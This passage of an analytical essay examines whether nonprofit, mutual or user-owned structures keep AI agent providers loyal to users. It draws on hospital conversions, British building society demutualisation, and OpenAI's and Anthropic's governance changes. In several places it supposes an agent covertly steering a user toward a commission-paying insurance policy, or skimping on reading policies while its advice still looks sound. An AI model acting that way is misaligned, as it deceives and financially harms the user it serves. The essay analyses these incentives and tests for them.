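Sceptics argue that a nonprofit hospital without nearby rivals will charge as much as it can, just as a company would. In 1996 an American court disagreed and allowed two nonprofit hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, to merge, partly because local business leaders on their boards had reason to keep prices down. The evidence since then has mostly supported the sceptics. In 2000 Evanston Northwestern, a nonprofit hospital group near Chicago, bought a nonprofit rival. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2007 that the merger had let the group raise its prices substantially.

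Cory Capps, Dennis Carlton and Guy David found no evidence that nonprofit hospitals in California were more likely than for-profits to respond to greater market power by providing more charity care or more unprofitable services.

Nonprofits also copy their competitors. When California began paying hospitals extra for treating many poor patients, private nonprofits and for-profits responded in much the same way, according to research by Mark Duggan that Sloan describes. Nonprofits responded more strongly where they had more for-profit competitors. Silverman and Skinner found that nonprofits were more likely to exaggerate diagnoses to Medicare when they faced for-profit rivals.

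Ownership appears to have some effect on prices. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes* cites several studies in which for-profit hospitals charged more than nonprofit and public ones, and private operators raised prices at the hospitals that Duggan and colleagues studied. A nonprofit hospital may charge a little less than a company would in the same position, but patients and insurers with no alternative cannot count on a low price.

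### Profits, services and deaths

After a hospital becomes for-profit, its operating margin usually rises and its wage bill falls. The new owner may gain less than these changes suggest. Herpfer and colleagues found no significant rise in total profitability, because a converted hospital pays taxes and receives fewer donations and grants. The drop in services for poor patients is better evidence of an effect of for-profit ownership than the drop in staff, since nonprofit buyers also cut jobs.

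Death rates change much less consistently after conversion. Picone and colleagues found that they rose, as did Duggan and colleagues. Joynt and colleagues found no change, and neither did Herpfer and colleagues in areas with a single hospital. Patient satisfaction fell after conversion in Herpfer and colleagues' data, but they could not use the state laws to rule out other causes.

Ownership therefore seems to affect which patients and services a hospital wants more than how well it treats the patients it admits. The patients who lost most were those who brought in too little money. An AI agent provider that became for-profit might likewise drop help that earns nothing, such as spending hours on a refused insurance claim, before it changed which insurance policy the agent recommended.

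## Whether the commitment lasts

The woman buying travel insurance might keep the same agent for ten years, and its provider could stop being loyal to her in year six. The provider might convert to a company with shareholders, as many hospitals did, or keep its legal form and slowly drop its purpose. Either would be mission drift, and the risk depends mostly on who would gain from the change and who must approve it.

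### Who gains and who must agree

A successful mutual or nonprofit builds up reserves because it has no shareholders to pay. The reserves protect its customers, but they also create a temptation to convert it into a company. If a mutual's current members can do this and divide the shares among themselves, they collect money that earlier members left behind. Future members would have benefited from the reserves but have no vote on the conversion.

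Suppose a retailer offers the members of a user-owned provider €100 each for their memberships because it expects to earn €10 a year per member from commissions. If the agent then steers members toward products that pay commissions, and this costs a member €5 a year, she comes out ahead for 20 years, or longer if she rarely uses the agent. The retailer can earn more than members lose if some of the commission comes out of insurers' profits. Because the retailer is paying for the members' trust, a more faithful agent will attract a more tempting offer.

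Managers of a member-owned provider have their own reasons to convert it into a shareholder-owned company, which can pay them in shares and often pays them more. They also usually choose the timing and write the documents that members read before voting.

A provider needs fewer people's agreement to drift from its commitment under the same ownership structure than to convert to a different one. A board can change a published policy at one meeting, and a manager can add a line to the system prompt without telling the board. Most of the evidence is about conversions, which are much better documented because members have to vote or a regulator has to approve.

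### How British building societies became banks

Building societies are British mutuals that take savings and lend money for homes. Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001), in *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, explain how hard it once was to reach a society's reserves. One way to dissolve a healthy society required the signatures of three-quarters of its members, who also had to hold two-thirds of its shares. The societies had built up £16 billion over 150 years, and no member could realistically claim a part of it. (The mutuals' trade body helped to pay for the study, which is sympathetic to mutuals.)

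The Building Societies Act 1986 let a society turn itself into a bank if half of the borrowers who voted and three-quarters of the savers who voted agreed, and at least 20% of eligible savers took part. To discourage people from joining just for the payout, Parliament reserved priority rights to shares for people who had been members for at least two years. But Abbey National, the first society to convert, wanted to give free shares to newer members too, and a judge held that the rule did not stop newer members from getting shares ahead of the general public. After that, anyone with £100 could open an account and hope for a windfall, and people who did so became known as carpetbaggers.

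Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the 15 largest societies gave up mutual ownership, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them (Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*). When the Act passed, observers had expected a handful of conversions at most. The table shows four of the conversion votes.

| Society | Year of vote | Share of votes for conversion | Average payment per member |
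|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax | 1997 | 98% (savers' votes) | £1,300 (forecast) |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Over 95% | £1,233 (forecast) |
| Nationwide | 1998 | 49.2% | None; it stayed mutual |
| Bradford & Bingley | 1999 | Over 62% | £610, after a forecast of £2,000 |

At Halifax, the three-quarters requirement offered no protection. *Green light for pounds 12bn Halifax stock flotation* (Treanor, 1997) reported that 5.15 million savers voted for conversion and 110,000 against. Cook and colleagues quote a Halifax manager who had earlier predicted what would persuade members: "The single argument that will convince them is the release-of-value argument." The Irish Times reported a nearly as one-sided vote at Woolwich. The Independent forecast that the year's conversions would distribute more than £20 billion to about 12 million people.

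Managers started every conversion before Bradford & Bingley's, and some profited greatly from them. The Cheltenham & Gloucester's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary when Lloyds Bank took it over. A campaigner for mutuals told Cook and colleagues that one Bradford & Bingley director's pay rose from £87,698 in the year before conversion to £221,530 in the year of conversion.

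Managers sometimes resisted conversion, though. In 1997 five people who wanted Nationwide to convert stood for its board and lost by almost three to one. The Independent reported that more than 1.3 million of the 3.5 million members voted, which suggests that members of a large mutual do vote when enough money is at stake. A year later the rebels forced a vote on conversion itself and came within two percentage points of winning, according to The Irish Times' *Nationwide members back board and remain a mutual*.

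The Irish Times reported that Nationwide's members turned down a windfall of around £2,000 each, while The Independent mentioned a proposal for £500. Nationwide calculated that a member with a £50,000 mortgage would save £250 a year if its rates stayed half a percentage point below its rivals'. A £500 windfall would have equalled two years of that saving, and £2,000 would have equalled eight. A carpetbagger with £100 on deposit would have lost only 50p a year from a half-point cut in savings rates, so either windfall would have exceeded a lifetime of those losses.

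The same split between borrowers and savers appeared at Bradford & Bingley, whose board opposed conversion. CNNfn's *U.K. thrift set for $4B IPO* (1999) reported that more than 62% of 1.5 million postal votes favoured it. But Cook and colleagues report that 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual, and that the result fell short of the legal requirement for conversion. The board went ahead anyway. A user-owned AI provider would have a similar divide between people who rely on its agent every day and people who signed up and forgot about it, and the second group might be much larger.

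### What happened to rates and to the banks

Heffernan (2005), in *The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour*, compared monthly interest rates at converted societies and remaining mutuals from 1995 to 2001. After conversion, the new banks paid savers permanently lower rates and charged borrowers permanently higher ones. The Independent found that Nationwide charged 8.1% on a standard mortgage when most converted societies charged 8.7%. On a £50,000 loan, the difference is about £300 a year, so the average Halifax windfall would have covered it for a little over four years. Cook and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that conversion leaves a typical mortgage borrower worse off after four years.

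The gap may exaggerate the effect of conversion, because the mutuals were also changing their prices. The Independent described them slashing mortgage rates to prove that they could undercut banks that had to pay dividends. They might have kept their rates higher if nobody had been threatening to convert them. Some of the money for the cuts came from reserves, and building societies' average capital fell slightly, from 8.4% to 8.29%, in one year of the cuts. Even without converting, present members were spending a little of what earlier members had saved.

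Supporters of conversion said that societies needed access to capital and the discipline of shareholders. Cook and colleagues found that the converting societies started with more capital than the others and tried to reduce it after converting. Northern Rock, a former building society, told a parliamentary inquiry that "mutual status does not encourage efficiency", according to the mortgage trade magazine MPA. Shiwakoti and colleagues compared the ten converted societies with ten large mutuals and seven banks from 1987 to 2007 and found no significant gain in efficiency from conversion.

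Converted building societies took more risk than those that stayed mutual. In the three years after conversion, the median converted society earned a return on equity of 26%, compared with 14% at the mutuals, while relying less on savers' deposits and more on borrowing from financial markets. Just before the 2007–08 financial crisis, converted societies had lent £4 for every £1 of deposits, and mutuals £1.26. Northern Rock's ratio passed £8.50 in the year it failed. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008 and Bradford & Bingley's mortgages that September. The other converted societies now belong to larger banks or have been absorbed by them, according to the Building Societies Association's list of former societies.

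That record is bad, but the comparison makes the mutuals and the banks look better than they were. Shiwakoti and colleagues chose mutuals that had stayed mutual and banks that were still operating, so their sample left out any that had failed or merged. Some converted societies also disappeared through ordinary takeovers, as when Barclays bought Woolwich in 2000 and Santander bought Abbey National in 2004. The societies that converted had relied less on savers' deposits while they were still mutual (75% of their funds, compared with 79% at those that stayed mutual), so they may have been more willing to take risks from the start.

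No building society has converted since 2000. In December 1997, HM Treasury's *The Building Societies (Transfer Resolutions) Order 1997* raised the required turnout among savers from 20% to 50%. Most of the remaining societies also began to make new members sign away any future windfall from a conversion to charity, a practice called charitable assignment. Shiwakoti and colleagues attribute much of the halt in conversions to this practice, though they add that many of the remaining societies are too small to become banks on their own. Nationwide was large enough and had nearly converted in 1998, so charitable assignment probably made a difference there.

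### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI started with much the same promise as a charity. OpenAI (2015) announced a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in commitments from donors and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that money over the next few years.

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. It announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the first round (OpenAI, 2019). Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, adds that donations had fallen because people who might have given to OpenAI were investing in its competitors.

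The subsidiary had several protections against drifting from its mission. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and investors signed documents accepting that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. But the cap on returns was loose. At 100 times the investment, it let someone who put in $10 million take out $1 billion before the nonprofit received any excess. OpenAI had also reserved the right to change the structure "as the world changes", and in 2023 it arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

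In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its most important power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had no seat on the board. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) mentions the episode as an example of the board's controversial role as overseer. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but employees with a stake in the company's success could make that right impractical to use.

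OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless it turned into a more conventional company with no cap on investors' profits (Ebrahim, *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). So by the time the attorneys general considered the plan, refusing to convert would have left OpenAI owing its investors billions. In December 2024, the company argued that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). It presented the plan as a way to make the nonprofit stronger and better funded (OpenAI, 2024).

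An early version of OpenAI's restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, according to Frazier. Former employees and academics wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and in May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the change to a public benefit corporation in October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. Delaware issued a "statement of no objection", and California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions and would not oppose the plan in court.

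The regulators preserved the nonprofit's right to choose the board but not the cap on profits. Ebrahim thinks they could have asked for more. When Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit has 26%.

Ebrahim also points out that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from a mission statement that had promised AI that "safely benefits humanity", and also dropped the founders' phrase about financial return. Willison, a software developer who compared the filings year by year, found that in 2018 OpenAI had already deleted a promise to share its plans openly. Dropping "safely" is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because OpenAI had publicly described its mission in almost the new words since 2019. Dropping the phrase about financial return made the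 filing match what the company had become.

OpenAI began testing advertisements about four months after the conversion. It could have sold them under the earlier structure too, so the timing cannot show that the conversion caused them.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued for $150 billion, claiming that it had abandoned its founding mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Time limits make gradual drift especially hard to challenge, because each step looks small when it happens, and the deadline for challenging the early steps may pass before the whole change is obvious.

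### Anthropic's changes without a new form

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, so its record is better evidence of how commitments can change while the legal form stays the same. In 2023 it promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if competitors did not. Its charter already allowed directors to put safety ahead of profit, and the trust that helps choose them was in place, but neither prevented the change.

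In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised an open statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. By November 24, the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably objected for different reasons.

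Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

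Defenders of the PBC model can fairly point out that Anthropic delayed its next product for safety reasons soon after listing, which is what the form is meant to allow. Critics can reply that the company itself chose the delay, its length and the conditions for ending it, just as it had chosen to drop the earlier commitment. The directors were free to make both decisions, so neither shows that the charter constrains them.

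These decisions concern danger to the public and are only indirect evidence about loyalty to users. A company could weaken a promise about dangerous models and still refuse every insurance commission. But like the old commitment to pause, Anthropic's policy of keeping advertisements out of Claude is voluntary, and the company can withdraw it without asking its users.

### What it takes to undo a mission lock

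A mission lock is a legal device that makes a purpose hard to abandon. The five main kinds differ in who can remove them and how well they have lasted.

| Lock | Who can undo it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves that nobody can ever receive | Usually only lawmakers | Held for building societies until Parliament changed the law in 1986 |
| A regulator's consent | The regulator | Kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control but not the cap on profits |
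| A special share | Usually its holder | Little tested at AI companies |
| A supermajority vote | Members or shareholders | Failed at Halifax, where 98% of the savers' votes were for conversion |
| A contract with users | The provider, if the terms let it make changes | Little tested for AI agents |

The building societies' experience suggests that removing the reward for converting is safer than making the vote harder to win. A three-quarters rule blocks a narrow majority, but it does nothing when nearly every voter expects a cheque. If members of the user-owned provider had signed away any proceeds from a sale when they joined, the retailer's €100 would go to charity and they would have no financial reason to accept it. The provider would have to require this from the start, because the societies that waited could bind only new members. It would also need to bar managers from taking shares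 or bonuses in a sale, since giving members' proceeds to charity would not remove the managers' incentive to convert.

One advantage of requiring a regulator's consent is that the regulator gets no share of the payout. State consent laws made hospital conversions rarer, and the threat of opposition seems to have changed OpenAI's plan. But a regulator may settle for concessions, and its later leadership may care less, as when the CFPB cancelled Navy Federal's refunds under a new administration. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources to supervise AI companies and proposes a federal charter for the companies instead.

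Special shares, such as the one that Anthropic's trust holds, don't depend on officials or on a vote of people who might be paid, but the holder can still give in to pressure. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit kept its legal control but still had to reinstate the chief executive it had dismissed, because most of the staff threatened to leave. To resist the same threat, a holder would need to be willing to lose most of the staff, and perhaps the company.

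None of these four locks would stop a provider from steering the woman to policy B without changing its legal form. A contract with her could, because the promise would cover the agent's conduct rather than the provider's ownership. But online services usually reserve the right to change their terms, so the provider could withdraw the promise by email.

The provider could make it expensive to withdraw the ban on commissions by promising each user €50 in the contract if it, or anyone who bought it, ever did so. With ten million users, withdrawal would cost €500 million, half of what the retailer in the earlier example was offering for the provider. The retailer would probably lower its bid or keep the ban. It could also leave the ban in the contract and break it secretly, and the woman would then have to prove that the agent had chosen policy B for the commission.

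## Whether a user-owned or nonprofit provider could raise enough money

The restrictions that keep a provider working in its users' interests also discourage investment, because people have little reason to put money into an organisation if they cannot receive its surplus, replace its board or sell it. A user-owned or nonprofit provider therefore has to find capital elsewhere. Capital here means money an organisation doesn't have to repay, such as savings from earlier years or money from selling shares. It covers losses and pays for things that earn money only later.

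### Growing out of surplus

Such a provider can ask its members for contributions, borrow, seek gifts or save its surplus. Gifts may be enough to start with, but OpenAI, whose backers promised $1 billion in 2015, decided within four years that it needed investors. Lenders usually want to see capital that would absorb losses before theirs. Over time, then, growth depends mostly on surplus:

g = r × b

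Here g is the yearly growth of capital, r is the surplus as a share of capital, and b is the share of the surplus the organisation keeps. A cooperative that starts with $100 million, earns a 10% surplus each year and keeps all of it reaches $1 billion in a little over 24 years. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach $117 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised in November 2026.

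| Return on capital | Share kept | Growth | Years to $1 billion | Years to $117 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 24 | 74 |
| 10% | All that is left after 21% tax | 7.9% | 30 | 93 |
| 10% | Half | 5% | 47 | 145 |
| 20% | All | 20% | 13 | 39 |

Members could shorten the wait by paying in. Ten million members giving $100 each would supply $1 billion at once. Otherwise the provider can grow faster only by charging its users more or returning less to them, which they joined to avoid.

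American mutual insurers show how slowly a user-owned company can build capital. *Evolution of Mutual Insurance Companies* (Muench, 2025) puts their median age at 120 years, yet 58% of them have $50 million or less in capital. Many are local insurers that may never have wanted to grow. State Farm did want to, and it became the largest American car insurer within 20 years of its founding in 1922. It now has more than $300 billion in assets, but much of that is set aside for claims. Insurance customers pay in advance, which gives even a young mutual a large sum to invest, whereas monthly payments for an AI agent provide no such reserve.

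### The sums at the frontier

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its share sale. Public investors bought $93.5 billion of Class A shares, and seven technology companies bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares. About $2 billion of the proceeds went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. To raise that much, the cooperative would need $11,700 from each of its ten million members.

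The company has promised to spend far more than it raised. Its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, totaled $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September. At that rate, the cooperative's $1 billion would last about five days. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest by 2045. Some of the total may never come due, because $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in an earlier filing carried conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

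These commitments are larger than the capital a company needs to raise, because customers' payments cover most of the spending. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. By that calculation, it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, which is still ten times what the cooperative's members would supply.

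Anthropic needs the rest mainly to protect itself against a bad forecast. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that it has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. Some contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. The company says it plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. Even so, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That swing of about $1.5 billion would have wiped out the cooperative's capital. A provider financed by its members could not safely sign contracts like Anthropic's, even if the members were loyal.

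### Insurers that went looking for capital

Mutual insurers cannot sell ordinary shares either, and many have become stock companies. Retirement Income Journal's *The Feeling Was De-Mutual* reports that around 2000 a dozen large American mutuals, including Prudential and MetLife, became stock companies or subsidiaries of mutual holding companies. As stock companies they could raise billions of dollars.

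Viswanathan and Cummins (2003), in *Ownership Structure Changes in the Insurance Industry*, tested whether a shortage of capital leads mutual insurers to convert to stock ownership. Among property and liability insurers, mutuals that later converted had significantly less capital relative to their assets than those that did not, and the shortage eased after conversion. Life insurers that converted were short of cash and other easily sold assets. Erhemjamts and Leverty (2010), in *The Demise of the Mutual Organizational Form*, also found that life insurers converted fully to gain access to capital and become more efficient.

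The evidence on life insurers is mixed, though. Carson, Forster and McNamara (1998) found in *Changes in Ownership Structure* that life insurers that converted had more capital relative to their assets than those that stayed mutual. Insurers with a lot of spare cash were more likely to convert, and the researchers suggest that someone may have wanted to take that cash. A need for capital is the most respectable reason managers can give members for a conversion, so managers will cite it in the documents whether or not it is true.

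A mutual insurer may say it is converting to stock ownership to gain access to capital even when it has little apparent need for more. Saucon Mutual, a small insurer in Pennsylvania, gave this as one of its reasons. By 2017 it had three employees, fewer than 400 policies and about $17 million in capital, and it had written hardly any new business since 2005. Muench reports that its share sale raised $3.25 million, less than a fifth of the capital it already had, and left two people owning 93% of the company. By 2023 it had still not resumed selling insurance.

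Capital rules also affect whether anyone starts a mutual. American mutual life insurers fell from more than 85% of the market in 1850 to about 15% in 2000, and the usual explanation is that regulation made investor-owned insurers trustworthy. Zanjani tested this in *Regulation, Capital, and the Evolution of Organizational Form in U.S. Life Insurance*, using companies founded between 1900 and 1949 and each state's insurance laws. Laws protecting customers were generally not associated with fewer new mutuals, but starting capital requirements mattered a great deal. Of the 138 mutuals that started from scratch, 114 did so in states that required at least $100,000 from a new stock company and no more than $25,000 from a new mutual. Where mutuals also had to raise large sums, they made up less than 4% of new companies.

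This weakens the sceptics' argument that good regulation made mutual insurers unnecessary. Mutuals may have declined partly because regulators began to require them to hold money they had no way of raising. A law that made every AI agent provider hold a large reserve against users' claims would protect users, but it might also shut out providers without shareholders.

### What a shortage of capital does to prices

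A customer-owned lender, such as a credit union, can respond to a shortage of capital by charging its customers more, without changing its legal form. In a 2004 report for the Filene Research Institute, which studies credit unions, the economist Robert Feinberg used a Federal Reserve survey of lenders' rates on new-car loans and unsecured loans. Credit unions that were short of capital appeared to charge their members more on both. For car loans, three of Feinberg's four measures of a shortage were statistically significant, according to American Banker's *Report Examines What Drives CU Pricing Decisions*.

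This follows from the growth formula, because a credit union that must build up capital quickly has to raise r, which it does by charging borrowers more or paying savers less. But among more than 6,700 credit unions at the end of 2009, those with more capital charged higher loan rates. Both could be true, since a credit union that raises its rates because it is short of capital will eventually have plenty. The institute's director used Feinberg's result to argue for lower capital requirements, which credit unions also wanted.

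Suppose a user-owned AI provider has $10 million of capital and earns 10% on it, or $1 million a year. If it has to grow by 30% in a year, perhaps to keep up with demand, it needs $3 million more capital, $2 million more than it earns. It could ask its members for the money, or it could let the agent move about 100,000 customers from policy A to policy B, which would bring in an extra €1.8 million without billing members.

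### Running an agent on someone else's model

A provider can avoid most of these costs by using a model that another company trained. Several companies, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, publish models that anyone can download and run. Others charge for the use of a model by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

The yearly bill for using a model is the number of users, times the tasks each one sets in a year, times the tokens per task, times the price per token. If the woman's agent reads ten policy documents of 15,000 words each, it processes about 200,000 tokens. If a million users each set 100 tasks of that size a year, or about two a week, their agents would process 20 trillion tokens. The table uses round, assumed prices for a cheap downloadable model and an expensive rented one, but actual prices vary widely and change often.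 It also includes $10 million for about 50 staff and their offices.

| Yearly cost, one million users | Cheap downloadable model | Expensive rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per million tokens | $0.50 | $5 |
| Use of the model | $10 million | $100 million |
| Staff and offices | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $20 million | $110 million |
| Cost per user | $20 | $110 |

OpenAI's Go plan, which shows ads, costs $96 a year. A user-owned provider with a cheap model could charge half that and still build up capital, but with an expensive model it would lose money even at the full price. It would need only a modest reserve because it would pay for the model according to use. A reserve covering three months' costs would be $5 million to $27.5 million, or about $5 to $28 a member. People join credit unions and food cooperatives on similar terms.

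The estimate depends heavily on how much members use their agents. If they began leaving their agents running for hours a day, token use could easily rise tenfold, and the cheap model would then cost as much as the expensive one does in the table. A flat subscription would also attract the heaviest users, so the provider would probably have to charge by use.

A provider that runs a downloaded model itself also needs many users to keep its cost per token low. Suppose a rented machine costs $20 an hour and can process 50 million tokens in that time. A million tokens costs $0.40 if the machine is always busy, but $1.60 if it is idle three-quarters of the time. A provider with a few thousand members would struggle to keep its machines busy overnight. It could instead pay a hosting company that serves many customers to run the model, or share machines with other cooperatives.

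A provider with low costs would still be tempted to take commissions. In the cheap case, serving a member costs the provider $20 a year, and a single sale of policy B earns it a €25 commission. A provider that took the commission could offer the agent for free and would probably grow much faster than one that charged for it.

### What the model's developer still controls

If a provider rents its model, the model's developer can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. According to Anthropic's filing, its ability to meet its commitments depends on growth in customers and revenue, so a provider that rents from a company in that position should expect it to charge whatever its customers will pay. A provider that has downloaded a model can keep its copy, though the copy will slowly fall behind newer models.

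Neither route lets the provider remove a preference for particular insurers that the model picked up in training. Such a preference could be deliberate, since some developers sell advertising or run shops. The tests of shopping and booking agents do not show that any developer has done this. In Hansmann's terms, the users of a cooperative would own the provider but still deal with the developer at arm's length, so the developer could exploit them.

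A provider can test for some of this bias cheaply. It could give the agent the same ten policies twice, swapping the insurers' names the second time, and check whether the agent still recommends the same terms. A thousand runs of 200,000 tokens would cost $1,000 even at the higher price. If one model failed, the provider could switch to another, which is easy for an organisation that isn't locked into buying computing until 2045. But the test finds only the kinds of bias that someone thinks to look for.

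### Raising money without giving up control

A provider that does need more capital has some ways to raise it without giving investors control.

Anthropic's Class N shares are the largest recent example of non-voting shares. The seven companies that bought them in November paid $83 a share, the same as public investors paid for Class A shares, which carry votes. That suggests the buyers put little value on a vote, though the founders' majority makes a Class A vote worth little anyway. Most of the buyers also had other reasons to invest because they are Anthropic's suppliers. Zinner points out that Google and the chip company AMD had already agreed to provide $12.5 billion of the $26 billion under certain conditions.

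A nonprofit cannot sell such shares itself, but it can own a company that does, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. Mutual insurers have a similar arrangement, in which policyholders own a mutual holding company. That company owns some or all of a stock insurer and can sell shares in it to outsiders. In most of the states that allow this, the holding company must keep at least 51% of the votes. Some of those states don't limit the share of profits it can sell rights to, so in theory it could sell 99%, though Muench notes that nobody has tested this.

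If a user-owned AI provider set up this way sold 49% of the profits, its members would still own €12.75 of the €25 commission on policy B. If it sold 99%, they would own 25 cents. The members could still elect the board, but the board would run the business almost entirely for other people's profit, which would remove the reason to expect customer ownership to discourage steering.

The results for insurers are not encouraging either. Muench studied all 85 American property and casualty mutuals that adopted the structure between 1995 and 2023. Mutuals with less capital, slower growth and higher costs were more likely to adopt it. Over the next five years the adopters became more profitable, but their capital did not grow significantly relative to their assets, according to a summary from Temple University's Translational Research Center (2025). The dividends they paid to their holding companies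 rose sharply in the fourth and fifth years. Racz, writing in the *New York University Law Review* when the laws allowing this structure were new, called access to capital their "ostensible goal" and concluded that they had flaws that no amendment could fix.

*Loans.* A mutual insurer can sell surplus notes, which are loans that regulators count as capital because the lenders are repaid only after all the policyholders. The regulator must approve the sale of the notes and every payment of interest or principal. Few investors want to lend on those terms, and those who do expect a high rate.

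Members may be more patient lenders. Baltimore Equitable, a mutual insurer founded in 1794, sold policies that lasted indefinitely for a single upfront payment, and those payments became the company's capital. A provider could sell lifetime memberships the same way. At a 5% return, a $400 payment would earn $20 a year, the cost of serving one member with the cheap model. A million such members would supply $400 million. They would be taking a considerable risk, because the provider could switch to a worse model or start taking commissions after they had paid. Letting them withdraw their money at any time would make them safer, but a rumour could then prompt enough withdrawals to empty the provider's accounts in a week.

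Debt can also give investors control indirectly, as OpenAI found when its 2024 funding was due to become a loan unless it converted.

*Public money.* Governments already help finance customer-owned lenders through the tax exemption, which lets a credit union keep its whole surplus. In the growth table, the cooperative reaches $1 billion six years sooner if it is exempt. Governments could also fund the model. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model that anyone can download, and documented its training data. A user-owned provider running such a model could look for commercial bias in the training data as well as in the answers. But Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models, and an agent with no conflict of interest would still serve the woman badly if it misread the asthma exclusion in policy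 B.

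## How far the evidence carries over to AI agents

Most of the evidence on whether ownership changes how an organisation treats people comes from insurers, lenders and hospitals. AI agents have the same main problem, that customers cannot judge part of what they get, but differ in other ways. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each difference.

| | Insurance | Lending | Hospitals | AI agents | Does ownership matter more or less for agents? |
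|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers check quality? | Only after a claim, and then partly | The rate, yes; patience with late payers, no | Manners, yes; medical care, hardly | The purchase, yes; the options it skipped, no | More for a user on her own, less if outsiders run tests |
| How close is regulation? | Close | Close | Close | Loose, mostly general consumer law | More |
| Who pays? | Customers, though insurers pay the seller | Borrowers, though dealers add a markup | Mostly governments and insurers | Users, advertisers or sellers | More, because sellers will pay for influence |
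| Can customers leave? | At renewal, but not with a claim open | Savers easily, borrowers at a cost | Rarely in an emergency | Easily at first, less so once the agent holds their records | Less for new users, more for old ones |
| Are their interests alike? | Fairly | Savers and borrowers differ | Patients differ, but seldom own the hospital | Very varied | Less, because users find it harder to govern together |
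| How much capital does it take? | A lot | A lot | A lot | Little with someone else's model, a vast amount to train one | More, because users could afford to own a provider |

The gap in regulation is the clearest reason to expect ownership to matter more for AI agents. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, finds no requirement that the companies behind an agent disclose their conflicts of interest. American guidelines on paid endorsements should apply in theory, but it's unclear how regulators would enforce them when an agent buys something without showing the user a recommendation. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a law that would forbid agent providers to benefit at their users' expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August. American life insurance was in a similar position in the 1840s, when mutuals spread because the law did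 little to protect policyholders.

Owners would also influence how much a provider spends on each task. Investor-owned insurers seem to employ fewer claims staff, and hospitals that became for-profit cut their wage bills. An agent provider has few staff to cut, but it can cut computing. If the woman's agent reads three policies instead of ten, the provider saves about 70 cents on a task that would cost a dollar on an expensive model. With a million users who each have 100 such tasks a year, it would save $70 million a year. The recommendation would look sensible to her either way. A provider funded entirely by subscriptions has this conflict of interest too, and it is close to the one Hansmann described in nursing homes.

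### An agent's conduct is easier to test

A researcher can put the same request to an AI agent a thousand times and change only the commission, whereas no one can send the same patient to a hundred hospitals. Liu argues that a board member or regulator needs a measurement for each configuration of an agent, so a test of last month's model and prompt would not be enough. Liu's method also checks whether the model writing the sales messages has refused or produced garbled or repetitive text, so that these failures are not mistaken for steering.

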